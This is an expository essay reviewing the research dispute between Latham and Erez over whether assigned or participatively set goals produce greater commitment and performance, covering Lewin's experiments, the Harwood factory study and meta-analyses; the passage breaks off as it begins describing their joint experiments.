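# Assigned versus Participatively Set Goals: Commitment, Performance and Instructed AI Systems

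## What the dispute over assigned and shared goals is about

In the psychology of work, goal setting means fixing a level of performance for someone to reach, usually within a set time. A sales quota is one example. Psychologists have studied such goals in offices, logging camps and laboratories since the 1960s, and they broadly agree that clear, demanding goals improve performance. For years they disagreed about who should set them. Some held that people commit more firmly to a goal they helped to choose, while others held that a goal assigned by a manager works just as well.

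The best-known opponents were Miriam Erez, who argued for participation, and Gary Latham, who thought it made little difference. In 1988 they published four experiments they had designed together, with Edwin Locke, the founder of goal-setting theory, as mediator. People who were curtly assigned a goal did worse than people who helped set theirs. When the assigned goal came with an explanation, the two groups did not differ reliably. The question now also arises for language models, because developers and users give them tasks as written instructions.

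### What a goal does

*Goal Setting and Task Performance* (Locke, Shaw and colleagues, 1980) defines a goal as the object or aim of an action. The task is the work a person has to do, and the goal is how well or how fast to do it. Two people given the same page of sums have the same task but different goals if one aims to finish many in half an hour and the other only a few. The distinction matters because a harder goal tends to raise performance on a task the person can do, while a harder task often lowers performance, since it may require skill the person lacks.

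The theory's core finding is that specific, difficult goals produce better performance than easy goals, no goals, or the instruction to "do your best", which leaves people free to decide afterwards that whatever they did was their best. In all 24 field experiments that Locke and colleagues counted, people with specific, challenging goals either outperformed those who were trying to do their best or improved on their own earlier performance. About 90 percent of all field and laboratory studies wholly or partly supported the finding. However, people with specific but moderate goals may do no better than those trying to do their best.

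*Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (Locke and Latham, 2002) reports the sizes of these effects from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. People given specific, difficult goals outperformed those told to "do your best" by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations, and people with harder goals outperformed those with easier ones by 0.52 to 0.82. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.42 puts the average person with a specific, difficult goal above roughly 66 percent of those told to do their best, and a difference of 0.80 puts that person above roughly 79 percent.

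Six of the laboratory experiments in the 1980 review found no relation between the level of the goal and performance. Locke and colleagues attribute most of these results to flaws in experimental design. In one experiment, which used a jigsaw puzzle, people had a 50% chance of reaching the easiest goal and less than a 3% chance of reaching the hardest, so the study never compared hard goals with easy ones. These explanations are plausible, but supporters of the theory proposed them after the results were known.

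The review lists four mechanisms by which a goal changes what people do. Suppose a warehouse packer who now packs 40 orders an hour adopts a goal of 50. The goal directs her attention to orders and away from tidying the bench. It raises her effort and keeps her going late in the shift, when she would otherwise slacken. It also gives her a reason to look for a better method, such as sorting the orders by aisle before she starts. For any of this to work, she needs the necessary ability and feedback on how many orders she has packed.

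All four mechanisms depend on her trying for 50. Locke and colleagues make this point against behaviorists, who wanted to treat an assigned goal as a stimulus in the environment. An assigned goal can hardly regulate the actions of a person who rejects it. The goal a person holds governs their actions, and a manager who announces a number has not necessarily led them to adopt it.

### Assigned, participatively set and self-set goals

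Suppose the packer's manager wants her to pack more orders. The same target, 50 an hour by the end of the month, can be set in three ways. The manager can tell her the target, which makes it an assigned goal. The two of them can discuss it and agree on 50, which makes it a participatively set goal. Or the manager can leave the decision to the packer, who chooses 50 on her own, which makes it a self-set goal.

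*Toward an Understanding of Goal Commitment* (Gescheidle, 1989) describes the drawbacks of each method from the employer's point of view. Workers who set their own goals may choose ones that are not very challenging, and researchers have used self-set goals mainly for comparison. Participation takes the most time because both parties have to agree, but it leaves the supervisor some control over how high the goal is set. Its expected benefit is that workers who have discussed the organization's wider aims will treat the resulting goal as their own.

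Participation in goal setting is also only one kind of participation in decision making. If the manager asks the packer how to rearrange the benches, she has a say in her work without setting a goal.

### Commitment, and what resembles it

Van Lill, Roodt and de Bruin (2020), in *Is there a general factor in goal commitment?*, trace the idea of goal commitment back to Locke in 1968, who defined it as unwillingness to abandon a goal together with continued effort to reach it. Including continued effort in the definition is awkward because effort is one of the things commitment is supposed to explain. Klein, Molloy and Brinsfield (2012), in *Reconceptualizing workplace commitment to redress a stretched construct*, define commitment only as a state of mind, a psychological bond of "volitional dedication and responsibility for a target", which may be a goal, a team or an employer. Under both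 definitions, a person committed to a goal is determined to reach it and reluctant to drop or lower it. Neither definition specifies who set the goal, so people can be committed to assigned goals. Experiments are needed to determine whether they commit to assigned goals as often or as strongly as to goals they helped set.

Goal acceptance is narrower than commitment. Kollar, in *Test of a Goal Model*, defines it as initial agreement with a goal, and it arises only where someone else has proposed the goal. The packer may sincerely accept 50 on Monday but be content with 45 by Thursday, in which case she accepted the goal but did not stay committed to it. Gescheidle noted that several researchers had used the two terms interchangeably, and Erez and Kanfer (1983), in *The role of goal acceptance in goal setting and task performance*, discuss how to influence acceptance at various stages between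 setting a goal and attaining it, which extends the term well past initial agreement. When an experimenter reports that participation did or did not raise "acceptance", one has to check what the participants answered and when.

It is hard to tell compliance from commitment by watching someone work. A person who complies goes along with a goal for outside reasons, such as pay or the boss's presence. Klein and colleagues put commitment on a continuum of bonds that runs from acquiescence, through a bond based on what the person stands to gain or lose, to full identification with the target. Locke and colleagues cite a study of woods workers in which goal setting improved performance only when the supervisor stayed on the job with the crew, which looks much more like compliance than commitment. Laboratory studies have a milder form of the same weakness, because volunteers usually do what an experimenter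 asks. A compliant participant and a committed one may get the same score after half an hour of adding numbers.

Van Lill and colleagues distinguish two ways people refuse a goal. Resistance is deliberate opposition, while withdrawal is avoiding the goal or disengaging from it. Resistance can be constructive. A packer who tells the manager that a goal of 50 is unrealistic because the scanner keeps failing is resisting the goal, but she may also be giving the manager useful information.

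Self-efficacy is a person's confidence that they can perform a particular task at a particular level. It differs from commitment, since the packer may be sure that she could manage 50 and see no reason to bother, or may badly want to reach it and doubt that she can. But confidence and commitment influence each other. Locke and colleagues treat accepting a goal as a choice that depends on how likely success seems and how much the person values it, so anything that raises the packer's confidence should make her readier to accept the goal. A good talk with the manager might raise it, but so might a good explanation from a manager who has already set the number.

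### Why hard goals are the test

Commitment should matter little when a goal is easy. If the manager asks for 38 orders an hour, the packer will reach the target whether or not she is committed to it, because she already packs 40. At 55 she has to work harder than she would like and risks failing, so settling for less becomes attractive. Suppose that an uncommitted packer does about 41 an hour whatever the target, while a committed one does 41 with the easy target and 51 with the hard one. Commitment then makes no difference with the easy target and a difference of ten orders an hour with the hard one. Psychologists call commitment a moderator here, meaning a variable that changes how strongly one thing (the difficulty of the goal) affects another (performance).

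Early attempts to show that commitment moderates the effect of goals on performance mostly failed. In *Commitment as a Moderator of the Goal-Performance Relation*, Tubbs (1993) attributed this partly to loose definitions of commitment. Tubbs conducted three studies and found the moderating effect for only one of three closely related concepts that had all been called commitment. Klein, Wesson, Hollenbeck and Alge later pooled 83 studies and found that commitment was critical for high performance especially when goals were difficult, according to *Goal Commitment*, a summary for practitioners of their 1999 work.

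If participation works by raising commitment, an experiment with easy goals will tend to miss the benefit even where it exists. Locke and colleagues describe a result that points that way. In a 1975 experiment on evaluating credit applications, Hannan measured acceptance by the gap between the goal people had received or agreed to and the one they were privately pursuing. Participation narrowed the gap, and the advantage grew as the goals became harder.

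### Why the goals have to be equally hard

Suppose a manager agrees targets with one group of packers and assigns targets to another, and the first group packs more. The difference may come from the targets rather than from participation. If the first group settled on 55 and the manager assigned the second 50, goal-setting theory already predicts the result, because higher goals produce higher performance whoever sets them. One should therefore compare the targets before concluding that participation itself is motivating.

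Latham and Yukl found in 1975 that, among loggers in the American South with little schooling, crews who took part in setting their goals outperformed crews with assigned ones. The participating crews had also set higher goals, which Locke and colleagues suggest may account for part of their lead. In Latham and Yukl's second experiment, with typists, goal difficulty and performance were the same under both methods. In a third study, engineers and scientists who participated set harder goals than their colleagues were assigned. The two groups did not differ significantly in performance, though the participating group did better against a control group. Locke and colleagues hypothesized from these three studies that participation helps only when it leads to higher goals than a supervisor would have assigned. Latham co-wrote their review, so it presents his side of the dispute as well as the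 evidence.

The remedy is to hold goal difficulty constant, for example by letting the participating group set its goals first and then assigning the same levels to the others. Matching people for ability also helps. In one study of clerical staff, supervisors considered ability when they set goals with employees but not when they assigned goals. The researchers warned that this difference alone might explain why harder goals went with better performance only in the participating group.

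Equalizing the goals removes one way in which participation might help, since people who have a say may aim higher, and a manager may welcome that. Latham and Erez disagreed about the effect that remains after this control, which the manager could not have obtained simply by assigning the higher goal.

### What the evidence has to answer

SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organizational psychologists, looks back at the 1988 study in *It Was Science at Its Best*. By its account, Latham argued that active participation had no substantial effect on commitment or performance, while Erez argued that acceptance following group discussion, and commitment, both predict performance. Each could be right about something, since commitment could be very important to performance even if participation did little to produce it.

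The question is whether people are more committed to a goal they helped set than to an equally hard goal they were assigned. Commitment is a state of mind, so researchers mostly have to ask people about it or infer it from the goals they privately pursue.

Even if participation increases commitment, performance may not improve. In Hannan's experiment, people who participated in setting their goals accepted them more fully than people with assigned goals, but performed no better. A manager who cares about output would call that a failure for participation, but one who worries about resentment, or about what happens when the supervisor is away, might not.

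If participation does improve performance, the reason may be motivational or informational. In talking over the target, the packer may grow more determined to reach it. She may also learn how the manager expects her to do it, or tell the manager something about the job that makes a better method possible. Locke and colleagues thought the informational benefit might matter more than the motivational one. In the most successful field experiment on participation they knew of, managers had used it to collect workers' ideas for doing the job more efficiently. A manager who knows a better method can explain it when assigning a goal, but if the gain comes from having a say in the goal, only participation will produce it.

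## The case that taking part in setting a goal raises commitment

Erez argued that people often reject goals that others impose on them, and are less likely to do so when they have a say. Her argument goes back to Kurt Lewin, a social psychologist who wanted to show by experiment that democratic methods change behavior more effectively than authoritarian ones. Lewin's students applied the idea in a factory, and Erez and her colleagues later developed it into a theory about goals.

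### Lewin's experiments on food

During the Second World War, the American government tried to change what families ate, and a Committee on Food Habits paid for Lewin's research. *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change* (Lewin, 1943) describes an attempt to get housewives to cook kidneys, brains and hearts, which many of them found repellent or thought fit only for the poor. The participants were 85 women in six Red Cross home-nursing groups in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, with two groups from each of three economic levels.

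One group at each level heard a lecture. A nutritionist linked the meats to the war effort, explained their vitamin and mineral content, described how to deal with the smell and texture, and handed out recipes. In the other groups, a discussion leader asked the women how well a direct appeal to housewives like themselves would work, and drew out their reasons for avoiding the meats. The nutritionist then answered these objections in seven to ten minutes and handed out the same recipes. At the end, these women voted on whether to try one of the meats in the coming week.

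Interviewers visited every participant seven days later. Four of the 41 women (10 percent) who had heard the lecture had served at least one of the meats, compared with 23 of the 44 (52 percent) who had taken part in a group decision. Three percent of the women in the lecture groups had served a meat that was new to them, compared with 32 percent of those in the decision groups.

The gap is large, but the experiment did not compare a shared goal with an assigned one. The lecture groups were given no goal, while the women in the decision groups had a definite action to take within a week. These women had also discussed how to tell whether they had carried out the decision, so they may have expected someone to check.

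A second experiment, which Ben Willerman conducted for Lewin in 1942, bears much more directly on the later dispute. Willerman tried to get the residents of eight student dormitories at the State University of Iowa to eat more whole wheat bread and less white. He paired dormitories that already ate similar proportions of whole wheat. In one dormitory of each pair, the residents discussed the proposal and voted on how far to raise their consumption. In the other, a student proctor read out a letter requesting the same level that the paired dormitory had chosen. This held the goal constant, which Latham and Yukl failed to do with their loggers three decades later.

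One dormitory voted to make whole wheat 66 percent of its bread, and another voted for 90 percent. Both reached their goals, while the dormitories that were asked to meet the same goals did not. The consumption records were poor, however. Bakers sometimes failed to deliver enough of one kind of bread, and one eager group told its waiter to put out only a few slices of white.

The questionnaires residents filled in afterwards are more informative. Willerman asked them how eager they had been for their group to succeed, on a scale from −4 to +4. The average was 3.6 in the dormitory that had voted unanimously for 100 percent whole wheat, and 2.6 in the dormitory that had been asked to meet the same goal. The differences were smaller in the 66 percent pair (2.5 against 1.9) and the 90 percent pair (2.8 against 2.0).

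Eagerness in the request dormitories also depended on taste. Residents who much preferred whole wheat averaged 2.3, compared with 1.3 for those who much preferred white bread. In the three dormitories that had agreed on their goals without a serious split, even residents who much preferred white bread averaged 3.3, although the four who preferred it most strongly averaged only 1.5. Lewin concluded that a group decision can largely override personal preference. If he was right, participation is very useful to managers, since workers seldom like every goal they have to pursue.

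The fourth dormitory showed the opposite result. Its residents chose the 100 percent goal by a small majority after a bitter argument, and most of them later said it was too high. Their eagerness averaged 1.0, half the level in the dormitory that had only received the request. They had participated as much as anyone, but many had lost the vote. Lewin took this to mean that the group's acceptance of the goal mattered more than how the goal was decided, and Erez defended a similar view forty years later. The experiment is suggestive at best, because it had only four pairs of dormitories and one pair contradicted the rest.

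Lewin's account contains four mechanisms by which a group decision might produce commitment:

- **Involvement.** A woman who has explained why she will not cook kidneys, and has heard an answer, has worked on the problem herself.
- **Active choice.** Lewin thought that a lecture leaves many courses of action open, whereas a decision "freezes" one of them and so carries over into what the person does at home.
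- **Consensus.** Each member sees that the others have agreed, which makes the goal a norm of the group. The divided dormitory lacked this.
- **Public commitment.** People who vote in front of their neighbors would find it awkward to back out.

None of these four mechanisms requires people to think of the goal themselves. The discussion leader in Cedar Rapids arrived with the meats already chosen and led the women toward a vote on trying them. A manager could likewise propose 50 orders an hour to a team of packers, ask them to discuss it and vote, and trigger all four without giving up much control over the number.

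### The pajama factory

The best-known test of these ideas in industry took place at the Harwood company's pajama factory in Marion, Virginia, whose owner, Alfred Marrow, had studied under Lewin. *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change* (Desmond and Wilson, 2018) reconstructs its history. Lewin's student Alexander Bavelas let workers decide their output as a group in 1942 and 1943, and Lewin reported a substantial and permanent rise in production. John French tried to replicate the result and at first failed. He blamed his own inexperience with democratic leadership and said his results improved as he became more skilled. His explanation may be right, but the method is hard to test if any failure can be attributed to a lack of skill.

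In 1947 French and Lester Coch, the personnel manager, studied what happened when the factory changed people's jobs. They published the results the next year as *Overcoming Resistance to Change*. Workers at Harwood earned a piece rate, meaning a set payment for each unit they produced, and a changed job came with a new rate and a new level of output to reach. Coch and French introduced small changes to the work of four groups:

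| Group | How the change was introduced |
|---|---|
| 18 hand pressers (control group) | Managers announced the new job and rate, said that competition made them necessary, and took questions |
| 13 pajama folders | Workers chose representatives, who helped design the job and set the new rate |
| Two groups, of 8 and 7 workers | Every worker helped design the job and set the new rate |

The pressers restricted their output, showed hostility to their supervisor and filed grievances about the piece rate, although a check found it slightly generous. Three of the 18 left within 40 days. Output fell at once to about two-thirds of its former level and stayed there for 30 days, according to Learn2Reinvent's *What One Pajama Factory Story Can Teach Us About Resistance to Change* (2019), a retelling on a company blog. In the other groups, the more fully people took part, the sooner they reached the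 new production level.

Coch and French broke up the control group of pressers after 32 days and scattered its members around the factory. Two and a half months later, they brought the 13 remaining pressers back together, gave them another new job of similar difficulty, and this time let all of them take part in planning it. The group quickly reached the desired output, which suggests that the pressers were not simply difficult workers. Burnes (2015), in *Understanding Resistance to Change*, stresses Coch and French's conclusion that resistance comes from the circumstances in which a change takes place, not from the character of the people who resist.

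*Overcoming Resistance to Change* became one of the most cited papers in management. *How to Deal With Resistance to Change*, a management article, calls the experiment the most systematic factory study of its subject and notes that the researchers had matched the groups for efficiency and cohesiveness. The groups still differed. Desmond and Wilson point out that Lewin had already described the pressers as a group that held its output to 50 units a day and turned on a member who produced more. The same pressers' later success partly answers this objection, but by then several had left and the rest had spent months apart, which could have weakened their habit of restricting output.

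The groups also received different explanations. The pressers heard a general statement about competition. For the participating groups, Coch and French held up two similar garments and said that one had sold in 1946 for twice the price of the other in 1947. These workers had both a more vivid reason for the change and a say in it, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Desmond and Wilson doubt that the reason was accurate, since consumer prices as a whole rose by 17 percent between June 1946 and March 1947. They also question how much the workers decided. The factory had recently recognized a union with the right to negotiate piece rates, but a union official said that nobody had told the union about the experiment, and Marrow confirmed that it had not been announced. The workers could help set the new rate as long as production went up. On this view, the experiment may have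 shown that participation is good at securing workers' compliance with management's aims, rather than their commitment to a goal they had freely considered.

### Acceptance as the missing step

In *The role of goal acceptance in goal setting and task performance* (1983), Erez and Frederick Kanfer argued that people accept goals more readily when they do not see them as imposed from outside. On their account, participation is one of several strategies for achieving this, and it works by changing how the person sees the origin of the goal.

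Christopher Earley and Ruth Kanfer (1985), in *The Influence of Component Participation and Role Models on Goal Acceptance...*, based their case on fairness and control. Suppose a packer argues for a target of 45 orders an hour, but the final target is 50. She may still regard the procedure as fair because she had a chance to influence the result. If she also had a say in how to do the work, she may feel that reaching 50 is within her control. Roberson, Moye and Locke (1999), in *Identifying a missing link between participation and satisfaction*, later found evidence linking participation to perceived fairness, though they were explaining satisfaction rather than commitment.

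Erez, Earley and Charles Hulin set out a two-step model in *The Impact of Participation on Goal Acceptance and Performance* (1985), in which participation raises acceptance of the goal and acceptance raises performance. Both steps have to work for participation to affect performance by this route, so they argued that it should not be expected to improve performance in every study.

Suppose participation raises packers' acceptance of a hard goal from 4 to 6 on a seven-point scale, and each extra point leads them to pack three more orders an hour. Participation then adds six orders an hour. If they would rate the goal 6.5 even when it is assigned, participation can add at most half a point, or one and a half orders an hour. A small experiment would probably miss an effect that size, and an easy goal would also hide the benefit.

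Erez, Earley and Hulin tested the model in two studies and found support for both steps. The evidence for the first step is stronger because an experimenter can randomly assign people to participate but can't randomly assign them to accept a goal. Skilled people may accept a hard goal because they know they can reach it, and they would perform better in any case. A correlation between acceptance and performance therefore overstates the effect of acceptance unless researchers control for ability and self-efficacy.

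Erez and Isaac Zidon had already examined what happens when people reject a hard goal, in *Effect of Goal Acceptance on the Relationship of Goal Difficulty to Performance* (1984). They gave technicians and engineers increasingly difficult goals. Harder goals went with better performance as long as people accepted them, as Locke's theory predicts. Once people rejected the goals, performance got worse as difficulty increased.

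The reversal strengthens Erez's case considerably. Erez and Zidon's result suggests that a packer who rejects a target of 55 may slow down from her usual 40, so her manager would have done better to ask for less. Because a hard goal can backfire if it is rejected, a manager who expects resistance has good reason to spend time on discussion. However, the experiment dealt with acceptance and did not show that participation is the best way to obtain it.

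### Which part of participation matters, and for whom

When people discuss a goal in a group, they both talk with their colleagues and help decide the goal. In *Participative Goal-Setting* (1986), Erez and Revital Arad separately varied whether people discussed the goal in a group, whether they had any influence over it, and how much information they received about the task. Group discussion and influence over the goal each mattered.

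This fits Lewin's emphasis on consensus and public commitment, neither of which can arise when an employee talks to a supervisor alone. It also gave Erez a reason to distrust experiments in which participation meant a private conversation between two people. But if much of the benefit comes from group discussion, a manager could assign the goal and then let the team discuss it.

Culture might also explain the conflicting results, since Erez had done much of her research in Israel and Latham had worked in North America. In *The Congruence of Goal-Setting Strategies with Socio-Cultural Values...* (1986), Erez compared degrees of participation in three sectors of the Israeli economy: private companies, enterprises belonging to the Histadrut (the national labor federation), and kibbutzim (communal settlements with a strong tradition of collective decision making). Group participation worked best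 in the kibbutzim, while assigned goals worked best in the private companies.

Erez and Earley then compared Israeli and American students in *Comparative Analysis of Goal-Setting Strategies Across Cultures* (1987). Participation raised goal acceptance in both countries. Performance differed more between the countries, because the Israelis did poorly when the experimenters assigned them very difficult goals, while the Americans did better with such goals.

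These results help Erez explain why North American researchers often found no advantage for participation, but they also narrow her claim. If assigned goals worked best in Israel's private companies, then participation is a good way to win commitment from people who expect to be consulted, but it may do little for people who see setting targets as the boss's job.

### Why uniformly high commitment could hide the effect

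Erez's main objection to the studies on the other side was that almost everyone in them was committed, however they had received their goals. When nearly everyone scores near the top, participation has little room to raise commitment, and there are too few uncommitted people to tell whether committed people perform better. In the first of the 1985 studies, by contrast, acceptance ranged from 1.70 to 6.75 on a seven-point scale, so the participants included both people who had almost rejected the goal and people who embraced it.

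A narrow range of commitment scores can greatly weaken the observed correlation between commitment and performance. Suppose the two correlate at 0.5 when commitment varies freely. If a study includes only people whose commitment scores spread a quarter as widely, and nothing else changes, the expected correlation drops to about 0.14. A researcher with a few dozen participants would probably report no relationship. Erez could therefore regard such studies as uninformative about her second step, and she suspected that something in how the experimenters introduced their goals had produced the high commitment.

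The objection is a weaker defense of her first step. If people who are simply given a goal are already about as committed as they can be, participation can hardly raise their commitment, which is close to what Latham had been saying.

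## The case that assigned goals are accepted just as readily

In the 1970s, Latham was the staff psychologist at Weyerhaeuser, a timber company that had found it very profitable to assign goals to logging crews. Senior managers asked him how to make the method even more effective. In *The Reciprocal Transfer of Learning from Journals to Practice*, Latham (2001) recalls finding an answer in the work of Rensis Likert, a University of Michigan psychologist: letting employees help set their goals instead of assigning them. After years of comparing the two methods, Latham concluded that people accept an assigned goal about as readily as one they helped to set, and that participation improves performance mainly by leading people to set higher goals.

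### From General Electric to the logging crews

Some of the evidence for participation came from General Electric. In a study published in 1965, Herbert Meyer, Emanuel Kay and John French, who had earlier run the pajama factory experiment, compared ways of appraising employees in the company's Flight Propulsion Division. Uhrmann (1970), in *Personnel Performance Evaluation in Research and Development Activities*, quotes their conclusion that a manager and an employee got "far superior results" by setting specific goals together than by merely discussing what needed to improve.

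The employees who did better had both a specific goal and a say in choosing it. Goal-setting theory predicts that the specific goal would have improved their work even if the manager had picked it alone, so the comparison does not show that having a say helped. The same three researchers reported in 1966 that more participation raised goal acceptance among employees with a strong need for independence, but not among the rest. Locke and colleagues note that later studies, including some of Latham's, found no similar pattern in motivation or performance.

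Latham and Yukl's 1975 study of loggers had a related problem, since the less educated crews, who gained from participation, had also set higher goals. Among crews with 12 to 16 years of education, participation made no significant difference. The educated crews were white and the less educated crews were black, so the study cannot separate education from race, and Locke and colleagues suspect that the company ran the program badly among the educated crews. The less educated crews who participated also reached their goals more often than crews with assigned goals, although higher goals should be harder to reach. This result favors participation more than Latham's later summaries suggest.

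Weyerhaeuser's engineers and scientists had also set harder goals when they participated. The four directors of research could not agree on how to motivate their staff, so Latham and his colleagues tested all their suggestions. They combined three kinds of goal (assigned, participatively set and "do your best") with three rewards (praise, public recognition and money), and added a comparison group in Oklahoma. People accepted assigned goals as readily as participatively set ones, so harder goals are a likelier explanation than greater commitment for why the participating group outperformed the control group.

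### Equal goals, equal performance

Latham and his colleagues ran nine experiments after the logging study. In eight of them, they found virtually no difference in performance between assigned and participatively set goals once they controlled for goal difficulty.

*The Effects of Participation and Goal Difficulty on Performance* (Latham, Steele and Saari, 1981) describes an experiment by Latham and Marshall in a government agency that wanted to define good supervision. They gave 76 employees 20 minutes to list things they had seen supervisors do that made the difference between good and bad supervision. Each employee had a goal for the number of behaviors to list, and was randomly placed in one of three groups. The first group chose their own goals, and the second agreed on theirs with the experimenter. Each person in the third group was assigned a goal that someone in the second group had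 agreed to.

The three groups did not differ significantly in goal acceptance or in the number of behaviors they listed. This result did not depend on age, education, rank or experience. The participants were employees doing work their employer needed, so the study was more realistic than most laboratory experiments. But the task lasted only 20 minutes, and nobody's pay or standing appears to have depended on it.

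When goals are copied from one group to another, a slow worker may also receive a goal that a fast worker agreed to, while an employee who helps set her own goal can choose one that suits her ability. Latham, Steele and Saari designed an experiment to test whether this mattered. They recruited 86 students and told them that a local company wanted its appraisals of supervisors checked. Each student averaged sets of seven ratings to two decimal places and converted each average into a letter grade. The experimenter stressed that mistakes could affect a supervisor's pay or promotion, though the supervisors were fictitious.

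Every student first did the task for five minutes, which measured their ability. In the participating group, the student and the experimenter then agreed on a difficult but attainable number of grades to complete in 20 minutes. The other students received their goals without discussion, in one of three ways. All the students heard that people with specific, hard goals get results.

| How the goal was set | Average goal | Average grades completed, adjusted for ability |
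|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the experimenter | 43 | 47 |
| Assigned, with the agreed goals handed out at random | 43 | 46 |
| Assigned, with each agreed goal given to a student of similar ability | 43 | 47 |
| Assigned at random from the hardest quarter of the agreed goals | 55 | 53 |

Students in the participating group felt they had more say, rating their influence over the goal at 8.9 out of 10, while the other groups averaged between 4.0 and 4.5. Yet they completed no more grades than students with equally hard assigned goals, and significantly fewer than students with harder ones. Matching goals to ability made no significant difference either, so the flaw in the earlier experiments was probably not serious. Based on these figures, a manager who wants more output would do better to set a harder goal than to involve employees in setting it.

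The experiment is a weaker test of commitment than it looks. In the three groups with equal goals, students on average beat their targets, so the goals may have been too easy to reveal differences in commitment. Latham and colleagues also left out of the performance comparison 14 students whose questionnaires suggested they had not accepted their goals. Participation might have won over such students, but it did not clearly reduce their number. There were three in the participating group, and five and two in the assigned groups with the same goals. The evidence that harder goals improved performance is not very strong either, because an overall test across the four groups found no significant difference, and the advantage of the hardest goals appeared only in a comparison the researchers had planned beforehand.

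In a longer study, Dossett, Latham and Mitchell matched clerical employees on an earlier performance appraisal, then randomly gave them assigned or participatively set goals. At the first appraisal afterward, acceptance was significantly higher among those with assigned goals, and performance was marginally higher. Three and six months later, the researchers found no significant differences. In a companion experiment with a selection test, people with assigned goals reached them more often, although the two groups scored about the same.

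Latham described this work differently in 2001, recalling that assigned goals had led to higher productivity in one of the two experiments and participatively set goals had done so in the other. The 1981 account is probably more reliable, since it was written two years after publication, gives more detail and agrees with the review by Locke and colleagues.

Latham and Steele (1983), in *The Motivational Effects of Participation Versus Goal Setting on Performance*, had students assemble toys. They varied whether the students helped choose the work method, and whether they had a participatively set goal, an assigned goal or an instruction to do their best. Students who participated felt they had more influence, but students in every group accepted their goals. Specific, difficult goals improved performance however they were set, and participation helped only to the extent that students set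 themselves difficult goals.

Most of this evidence comes from one researcher and his collaborators, but two field studies by John Ivancevich provide some independent support. Among sales staff, he found no significant difference in performance between assigned and participatively set goals. Among maintenance technicians, those with assigned goals improved more on costs and service complaints, while those who helped set their goals did better on safety. But Ivancevich did not check whether the goals were equally hard, so his results can't isolate the effect of participation.

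### Why people might accept a goal they had no part in choosing

Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote about management in the 1930s, offered one explanation. He held that a manager's authority depends on whether subordinates accept it. Uhrmann summarizes the related idea that people stay in an organization only as long as they get at least as much from it as they contribute. Within those limits, Barnard argued, each person has a "zone of indifference", a range of orders they will accept without question. The packer took a warehouse job expecting someone to tell her how much to pack, so a target of 50 may fall well inside her zone, while an order to work through her lunch break does not.

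On this account, discussing the target with the packer is unnecessary because she was never going to dispute it. But the zone has a limit, and very hard goals are likely to lie near it. Erez and Zidon's engineers, whose performance fell when they rejected hard goals, had presumably reached that limit. Barnard's argument also explains obedience better than commitment. The packer might go along with a target of 50 without caring whether she reaches it, so the argument does not account for people who say they are as determined to reach assigned goals as others are to reach goals they helped set.

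Likert's principle of supportive relationships comes closer to explaining this. He argued that people work well for managers who treat them as capable and valued. Although he favored participation, he pointed out that assigned goals might succeed because supportive supervisors assign them. If so, Latham's participants may have been responding to the respectful treatment that both groups received. We cannot tell from Likert's surveys of organizations which element matters, because the management style he recommended combined supportive relationships with group decision making and high performance goals.

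Latham and Saari tried to separate the ingredients with a brainstorming task. A supportive experimenter reassured students that they could do the task, encouraged questions, and asked them to do things instead of telling them. Students set higher goals with this experimenter than with an unsupportive one. The comparison was inconclusive, though, because students thought the experimenter was behaving supportively in both conditions. (This was also the exception among the nine experiments, in which participation improved performance, perhaps because it prompted students to ask questions about the task.)

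Gerald Salancik, an organizational psychologist, suggested that managers show confidence in people by assigning them hard goals. If a packer is asked for 50 orders an hour, her manager seems to believe she can pack 50. If she trusts the manager's judgment, her self-efficacy should rise, and she should be readier to commit to the goal. She may not get this encouragement from a participatively set goal if she suggested the number herself. The argument is strongest when the manager knows her work. A manager who gives every packer the same number, or is known for setting impossible targets, shows little confidence in any of them.

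### What the pooled results show

Two meta-analyses of goal setting, Tubbs (1986) and Mento, Steel and Karren (1987), appeared before the joint experiments. Both found much stronger evidence for hard, specific goals than for participation. The 1987 paper, *A Meta-Analytic Study of the Effects of Goal Setting on Task Performance*, still found a small advantage for participation. Across seven studies with 343 people, those with participatively set goals outperformed those with assigned goals by 0.21 standard deviations. In the six studies that held goal difficulty constant, with 267 people, the advantage was 0.20.

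If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.20 puts the average worker who helped set a goal above about 58 percent of workers with assigned goals. Mento and colleagues equate it with a 4 percent gain in productivity, or two extra orders an hour for a packer who does 50. Their estimates for the benefits of hard goals and of specific, hard goals were more than twice as large.

All seven studies came from Latham and his collaborators, so his own pooled data slightly favor participation. A small benefit is compatible with a string of statistically insignificant results. With 25 people in each group, as in the government agency, an experiment has only about an 11 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.20. An 80 percent chance would require nearly 400 people in each group. Eight null results in small experiments are therefore much stronger evidence against a large benefit than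 against a small one.

The pooled estimate is uncertain. By a rough calculation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the six controlled studies runs from just below zero to about 0.44, a range that includes both no benefit and a substantial one. The studies also include Latham and Saari's exceptional experiment, which may have raised the average. Mento and colleagues called the finding inconclusive because so few studies were available, and that seems right.

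### Whether commitment was too high for a fair test

Latham's findings fit Erez's objection that nearly everyone in such experiments was already committed. The toy assemblers accepted their goals in every condition, and 72 of the 86 students who graded supervisors passed the researchers' cutoff for acceptance.

Latham replied that this is normal in workplaces. People usually apply for their jobs, expect a supervisor to set targets, and have reasons to stay on good terms with that supervisor. If they commit to reasonable goals anyway, a manager gains little from participation, whose main benefit is getting people to accept goals they would otherwise reject. An experimenter might be able to create low commitment and then raise it through participation, but that would not show that managers commonly face low commitment.

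This answer is convincing for an ordinary target from a decent supervisor, but less so for work in general. The pressers at the pajama factory were ordinary employees too, and they resisted the job managers imposed on them. Latham also relied partly on students who had volunteered for a short task, and their willingness to cooperate is weak evidence of what a packer will do in the third month of a target she thinks is unfair. His laboratory work also did not cover a cold or dismissive boss, since even the experimenter who was supposed to be unsupportive came across as supportive.

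## The four experiments Latham and Erez designed together

Latham's experimenters had been friendly when they assigned goals, while Erez's had assigned them in a couple of bare sentences. The two researchers noticed this difference when Edwin Locke helped them compare their methods. Latham, Erez and Locke reported the four experiments that followed in *Resolving Scientific Disputes by the Joint Design of Crucial Experiments by the Antagonists* (1988). They concluded that Erez's brief instructions were the main reason the earlier results had conflicted.

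### How the two sides worked together

According to Farrelly's (2010) blog essay about the study, *Exemplary Antagonism*, Latham and Erez came together with Locke because they both knew him. Each first went through the other's experiments systematically. Then, with Locke present, they listed the differences in procedure that might have produced their different results.

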